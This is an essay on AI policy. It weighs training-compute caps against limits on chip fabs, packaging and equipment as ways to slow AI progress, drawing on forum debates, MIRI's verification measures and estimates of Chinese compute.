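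If a cap stopped chip spending from growing, buyers would spend the same amount each year on chips that kept improving. In the illustrative calculation, output over the three years would be 0.89, 1.33 and 1.98, and the stock would reach 5.2 instead of 15.6. That is a large reduction, but it would still leave five times today's compute. Chips would therefore probably keep piling up under a cap unless it cut chip spending well below its present level.

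### Why start with research?

If a cap on training won't stop the build-up of chips, anyone who fears that build-up has to act on chips directly. In another LessWrong post, the writer complained that the press scrutinizes AI software but covers advances in chips as feel-good technology stories. They thought the world's output at the time, roughly 50 million graphics chips a year, was unlikely to threaten humanity's survival however good the software became, so slowing or halting more advanced chip factories could be a simple protection. They wanted people to see new hardware more as they see progress in biological or chemical weapons, and suggested that even commenting regularly on news articles about chips might help.

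A commenter asked why the author wanted to restrict research rather than who could buy and run the chips. The author replied that research was the earliest stage that would be an effective target. If nobody does the research, a secret factory is less likely, and without the factory there is no certification scheme that could fail or that politicians could interfere with. The commenter understood the reasoning but still wasn't sure research was the best target.

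The reply makes sense for a slow-moving danger. If existing chips are safe with any software, any number of them can be made, and only better chips matter. The author admitted that restricting hardware wouldn't necessarily help if the world already had enough compute for a sudden, dangerous advance. Anyone who worries about the total stock has less reason to start by restricting hardware. A different commenter preferred to pause chip factories, since a fab that opens five years late is harder to make up for than a delay in software.

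### Altman's fabs

In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the overhang argument to defend building powerful AI soon. He wanted a slow "takeoff", a gradual move from roughly human-level AI to something far more capable, and thought that starting earlier would leave less spare compute that could speed it up. A year later, newspapers reported that he was seeking up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips.

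In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* (2024), Garrison Lovely pointed out that if scarce chips make takeoff slower, a huge increase in supply makes it both faster and sooner. Lovely predicted that Altman wouldn't raise the full sum he sought, but noted that even 1% of it would nearly double the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment.

In the LessWrong discussion of Lovely's post, a commenter, Logan, defended the plan. He thought catch-up growth after a pause was the dangerous kind, and that advancing every technology together would leave a new AI fewer sudden gains to exploit. An opponent replied with two thought experiments. If the next century's technical progress all happened tonight, powerful AI would arrive tomorrow and takeoff would be extremely fast. If everyone on Earth slept for twenty years and then carried on, takeoff would come later but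 be no faster. So hurrying doesn't always make progress smoother, and delay doesn't always make it more abrupt. The effect depends on which bottleneck people relieve. If the bottleneck is the number of chips, as many people expected, making more of them is the worst thing to do for a slow takeoff.

Logan conceded that he might have got carried away. An engineer who had worked on AI chips then made a better case for the fabs. He thought the danger came from powerful idle chips, which could suddenly be put to use. If every new chip went straight into an AI cluster, developers would see problems as they scaled up. He also expected chips specialised for current models to be little use for a very different and more dangerous kind of AI. His opponent answered that fabs make whatever is most profitable, so new ones would also make flexible chips cheaper, and that the surest way to avoid idle chips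 is not to make them.

The engineer's point about feedback has some merit, and chips have not been sitting idle. Epoch AI reports tight supply and a rise of about 30% in the hourly price of AI chips in 2026. But if developers use new chips as fast as they arrive, extra fabs speed up AI progress, and more feedback doesn't give anyone more time to act on it. The engineer's case also assumes that developers are allowed to train larger models as the chip supply grows. Under a cap they wouldn't be, so new fabs would mostly add to the overhang. Logan himself still thought that limiting training runs to 10^26 FLOP for a decade would make it easy for a rogue developer to leap past everyone else. That is a reason to want fewer fabs while such a cap lasts.

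## Whether chip production could be stopped, and whether it is the right target

In April 2026, a LessWrong writer proposed an international agreement to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them.

He had just seen a documentary that seemed to offer a choice between governments spying on everyone and terrorists using AI to build biological weapons. He argued that removing the hardware would avoid both. Policing how people use AI means watching a very large number of people, whereas only a few companies can make the chips, and most of the chips are in data centres that are hard to hide.

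Under his plan, the United States and China would agree first, with ways to check on each other, which he thinks might be enough to bring other countries along. Governments would buy out the companies involved and buy back unrecorded chips, perhaps at well above the market price to encourage owners to hand them in. Authorities might have to monitor former industry workers in case they resumed work in secret, but he says this would fall far short of mass surveillance.

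His reasons for thinking it feasible are mostly updated versions of Branwen's. He adds that no single TSMC employee knows enough to reproduce its chips, which is why Chinese industrial espionage has gained less from TSMC than from other companies.

He says the plan works less well the longer governments wait, because chips and chipmaking knowledge spread and the models that anyone can download get better. Any round-up would miss some chips, and the later it came, the more someone could do with those chips. Governments might then resort to mass surveillance, or bomb data centres in a panic after a disaster. So the plan's main attraction, that it needs little surveillance, lasts only while a dangerous model needs more chips than anyone could hide.

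### What would happen to phones and laptops?

A reader asked whether he wanted to shut down TSMC entirely. He seemed to expect companies to go on making phones and laptops, but he also talked about closing mines, which would affect everything that contains high-grade silicon. In his post, he says only that consumers would lose little apart from AI if a decade of progress in AI hardware were undone, because phones and laptops haven't improved much lately. But making phones, even to a ten-year-old design, would still require a fab.

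Another reader compared the plan to fighting cholera by cutting off the water supply. Someone replied that for now it would be enough to stop building more compute, which is a much milder plan than the post's.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have a better answer in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Phone chips and AI chips come partly from the same factories, but they differ enough that inspectors could let a plant make phone chips and not AI chips. Inspectors could also monitor the later steps, since AI chips use nearly all the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory.

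The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has described what such inspectors might do. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists five measures for chip manufacturing and grades how ready the technology is. "High" means there are no technological hurdles, and "low" means nobody has a working prototype.

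| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Watch for the construction of new fabs | High |
| Restrict equipment and materials, such as EUV machines and wafers | Medium |
| Inspect working fabs, for example to enforce a limit on output or a list of approved designs | Medium |
| Close fabs and verify the closure by satellite or electricity use | High |
| Check that new chips contain hardware for enforcing rules on their use | Low |

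By these grades, it's easier to verify that a fab has closed than to check what a working one makes. A plan that lets fabs keep making phone chips would therefore be harder to police than one that closes them.

These are five of the paper's 35 measures, and most of the others concern existing chips, models and research. Of the paper's five plans, only the "Chip Production Moratorium" depends mainly on ending production. Rival states could easily check compliance for themselves, and as a last resort one state might impose the moratorium alone. Barnett and colleagues think controls on existing chips and on algorithmic research would help, but might not be needed to delay dangerous AI by decades. Yudkowsky and Soares want all three from the start, though they call their plan a first draft.

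### Could Europe do it through ASML?

An EA Forum commenter suggested a narrower approach, in which the European Union would tell ASML to service only fabs that reserve their chips for AI companies that follow certain rules. This would need no treaty, and AI companies couldn't escape it by moving abroad. It would also take effect sooner than a ban on selling new machines, because fabs depend on ASML to keep their existing ones running. If everyone complied, the fabs would in effect be enforcing rules on AI developers, and the supply of chips wouldn't fall.

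Someone already working on the idea replied that the Dutch government, not the EU, controls ASML's exports. The United States also claims a growing say through rules covering products with even a small share of American parts. Officials in European capitals paid little attention to AI's long-term importance. ASML might also threaten to move, though probably not soon.

The plan could still work, but its supporters would have to persuade the Dutch government, and probably the US government, instead of the EU. A bigger problem is that the threat is hard to carry out. If ASML stopped servicing TSMC's machines, the world would lose phone chips along with AI chips, and TSMC knows that no government wants that.

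### Would somebody cheat?

The April proposal describes the United States as the main obstacle to a deal, because it is so far ahead and racing so hard. Other LessWrong writers worry more that the United States would spur China to speed up and then stop alone.

China would start far behind. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, which belongs to Huawei, the country's biggest developer of AI chips. They estimated that its capacity was equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page projects 141,000 by early 2028. At that rate of growth, the site would take about six years to match Colossus 2, even if Colossus 2 did not grow.

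Huawei would find it hard to make up the difference. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei produces roughly a twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia, and they think export controls make it unlikely to catch up by 2030. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China could supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

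This supports Branwen's old reply that a lone holdout would struggle without foreign suppliers. If every country but China stopped making AI chips, the others would probably keep their lead for some years, as long as they kept their existing chips. The April proposal would have them dismantle those chips. They would lose their lead if China didn't do the same, so the proposal depends on China's agreement far more than a halt in production does.

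Cheating by companies is less of a worry, at least at first, because inspectors would notice even an underground data centre. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that running 10,000 advanced chips on diesel generators inside a mountain would take about one tank truck of fuel a day, and 200,000 chips would take twenty. Anyone who needed only a few hundred chips to cheat would be much harder to find.

### Would the old chips be enough?

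That could happen if algorithms keep improving. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, though this is very uncertain. If it fell by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 chips in four years and about two chips in ten years.

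Some recent evidence suggests that progress may be speeding up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses the log-perplexity figures that OpenAI published for 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. It fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

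However, better predictions can come from more compute as well as from better algorithms. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, thinks the jump has an ordinary explanation. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used its spare compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Mowshowitz also reports, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the graph's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it.

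If gw is right, the graph shows how quickly a developer can use up an overhang, which is a reason to limit chips. It doesn't show that algorithms alone are improving seven times faster.

Algorithmic progress also depends on compute, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In a LessWrong discussion about halting data-centre construction, one commenter guessed that about half of algorithmic progress comes from growth in hardware, so that without this growth AI would advance at a quarter of its present speed. Another commenter tested the guess with a forecasting model. By default, the model predicted automated coding in 2030 and superintelligence 16 months later. Stopping compute growth at the start of 2027 delayed automated coding to 2039. Stopping it at the start of 2029 delayed automated coding by only about a year, to March 2031, though superintelligence then took another four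 years.

The second result is a better guide than the first, more favorable one, because the start of 2027 is only weeks away and limits on chip production don't work that fast. In the second result, superintelligence still comes almost four years later. For most of that extra time, AI can already automate coding, which may be when safety research is most useful.

None of this supports the claim that halting chip production alone would delay AI by decades. A delay that long would require algorithmic progress to become very slow once compute stopped growing, or governments to restrict research as well. Yudkowsky and Soares think governments could restrict it, since only a few hundred or a few thousand people have the skills to improve frontier algorithms and most of them wouldn't break the law. They concede that this gets much harder once AI can do the research.

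### Who would control the compute?

Another LessWrong writer, who had advised the US government on chip export controls, thinks strict control of the world's compute could be worse than the danger it is meant to prevent. Whoever ran the system would hold enormous power and might use it to make authoritarian rule permanent, which the writer says could be worse than no future at all. The writer thinks this outcome is especially likely while democracy is declining.

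People who favour strict controls often point to uranium, which governments already police without oppressing anybody. The writer replies that uranium in bulk has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can make sure it goes to power stations without needing to know what people do with the electricity. But AI chips are general-purpose, so an inspector who wants to prevent dangerous uses has to look at what everyone is doing with them. The writer spent months looking for a technical way round this and concluded that there probably isn't one, though some export controls and checks on customers still seemed justifiable.

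This is a powerful objection to monitoring every use of AI chips, but a much weaker one to banning their production, because inspectors at a fab don't need to know what any customer is computing. In that respect, a fab is more like a uranium enrichment plant than a data centre is. A commenter argued that an AI treaty would need a world government able to crush any opposition, since the nuclear treaty had failed to stop North Korea. But as Branwen had argued, a country would find it harder to make chips in defiance of a ban than to build a bomb.

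A production ban would still concentrate power in two ways. Whoever decided which chips count as AI chips would have power over the electronics industry. The ban would also strengthen the few American companies that own a large share of existing chips, because those chips would become more valuable. Buying the chips back would solve the second problem, but finding them all would bring back some of the surveillance. Barnett and colleagues admit that their measures would greatly expand international authority over AI, but they argue that controlling dangerous AI after it is built would require far more intrusive measures and might not work.

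### Is chip policy a distraction?

Even if governments could stop chip production safely, people who worry about AI might do better to spend their effort elsewhere. A 2025 EA Forum post argued that chip production policy would come too late if AI arrives soon and would be irrelevant if it arrives late.

The first half of the argument is that policies on fabs and power plants matter over the next decade but not before 2028, so they can't affect a very rapid advance in AI in the next couple of years.

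The second half argues on economic grounds that if AI develops gradually, chips will go wherever they earn the most, and bans will raise prices, as taxes do, without stopping the flow. A chip a quarter as efficient is still worth running where electricity costs less than a quarter as much. The countries that gain most will be those that put AI to good use, wherever the chips are. For example, a Chinese factory could rent an American model, while regulators could stop American patients from using AI therapists.

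Commenters who work on chip policy objected that "soon" and "late" leave out a long period in between. One estimated that controls on chip sales affect AI systems within a year or two, and that controls on chipmaking equipment imposed in 2025 would affect them by about 2030. Chips also aren't interchangeable like oil. China's best-known lithography firm had spent 23 years trying to make its own advanced machines and still had almost no share of the market.

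The author conceded a good deal to the commenters. In one addendum, the author called the whole question "very much unclear" and asked for more explicit reasoning about how these policies are supposed to help. In another, the author said that the commenters' points should materially change the conclusions. The author was still not convinced that policy on chip production matters, but thought that export controls probably do. In the comments, the author accepted the 2030 date for equipment, but pointed out that this would be too late for anyone who expects the decisive events by 2029 or 2030.

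The post was about which country would win a race, and only half of its argument, the point about timing, also applies to slowing everyone down. If dangerous AI is two years away, that point is a good argument against campaigning for a ban on new fabs, but not against an order to halt production or packaging, which would work much faster.

The economic half of the argument doesn't apply to slowing AI. Where chips end up may hardly affect a country's growth, but the speed of AI progress depends on the total number of chips. If chips always reach the highest bidder despite limits on trade, that is a reason to prefer limits on production.

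### Which part of the industry should governments limit?

Calero (2026), in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, makes a stronger case for leaving chips alone because he proposes an alternative. He divides the industry into deployment, training, research and development, and the computing infrastructure that supports them, and thinks governments should act on whichever part creates the risk. For example, they should tax the deployment of the most capable systems if AI is putting people out of work, and limit the compute that companies use to develop better models if the danger is catastrophe.

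Calero would cap each company's yearly research and development compute, with a tax that rises as the company approaches the cap. By the one estimate he cites, final training runs use only about a tenth of this compute. Most of the rest goes to experiments and other development work, where most algorithmic progress happens, so a cap on training runs alone wouldn't directly control that progress. He keeps a training-run cap as a backstop, to stop a company from putting its whole allowance into one giant run. A company could get a larger allowance if its safety case were approved.

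He rejects a moratorium on data centres because it would restrict everyday uses of AI as much as research, and would also affect valuable scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In a footnote, he dismisses limits on fabs and chipmaking equipment, saying the collateral damage would be "overwhelming" and that such limits are too far removed from what creates the risk.

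Calero is right about a general limit on fabs. He doesn't consider a limit on packaging or high-bandwidth memory, which would spare most other electronics but would still restrict chips that serve customers along with chips that train the next model. His own plan, a cap on each company's research compute, separates the two uses only if companies report them honestly. Research compute is spread over many jobs, and Calero admits that a dishonest company could label some of it as serving customers. He also notes that companies might split themselves up to get several allowances, and that a cap on each company holds back only the leaders while the others catch up. A limit on chip production avoids these problems, because inspectors would count chips and wouldn't have to classify how each one is used.

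Calero also acknowledges that a long slowdown gets harder to enforce as hardware and algorithms improve. Governments must eventually either relax the limit or restrict hardware and algorithms themselves, which he expects to be very costly. So the slowdown would need the measures he dismissed, unless it is short or weaker demand alone holds back chip progress.

Limits on chips and caps on training runs compete for campaigners' time and politicians' patience. A government that wanted to slow AI next year should start with a cap, which could work at once and would barely affect ordinary chip buyers. If it expected to lift the cap within a year or two, it could reasonably ignore new fabs and lithography, since limits on those would hardly have begun to work by then. But a cap meant to last ten years would probably need limits on chip production and algorithmic research to remain enforceable.

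Limits on chip supply need a cap on training even sooner, because without one developers can move chips from serving customers to training. Both policies also need a record of where the chips are. Barnett and colleagues say governments already have the technology to track shipments through manufacturers and distributors, and should start soon because tracking gets harder with every chip sold.
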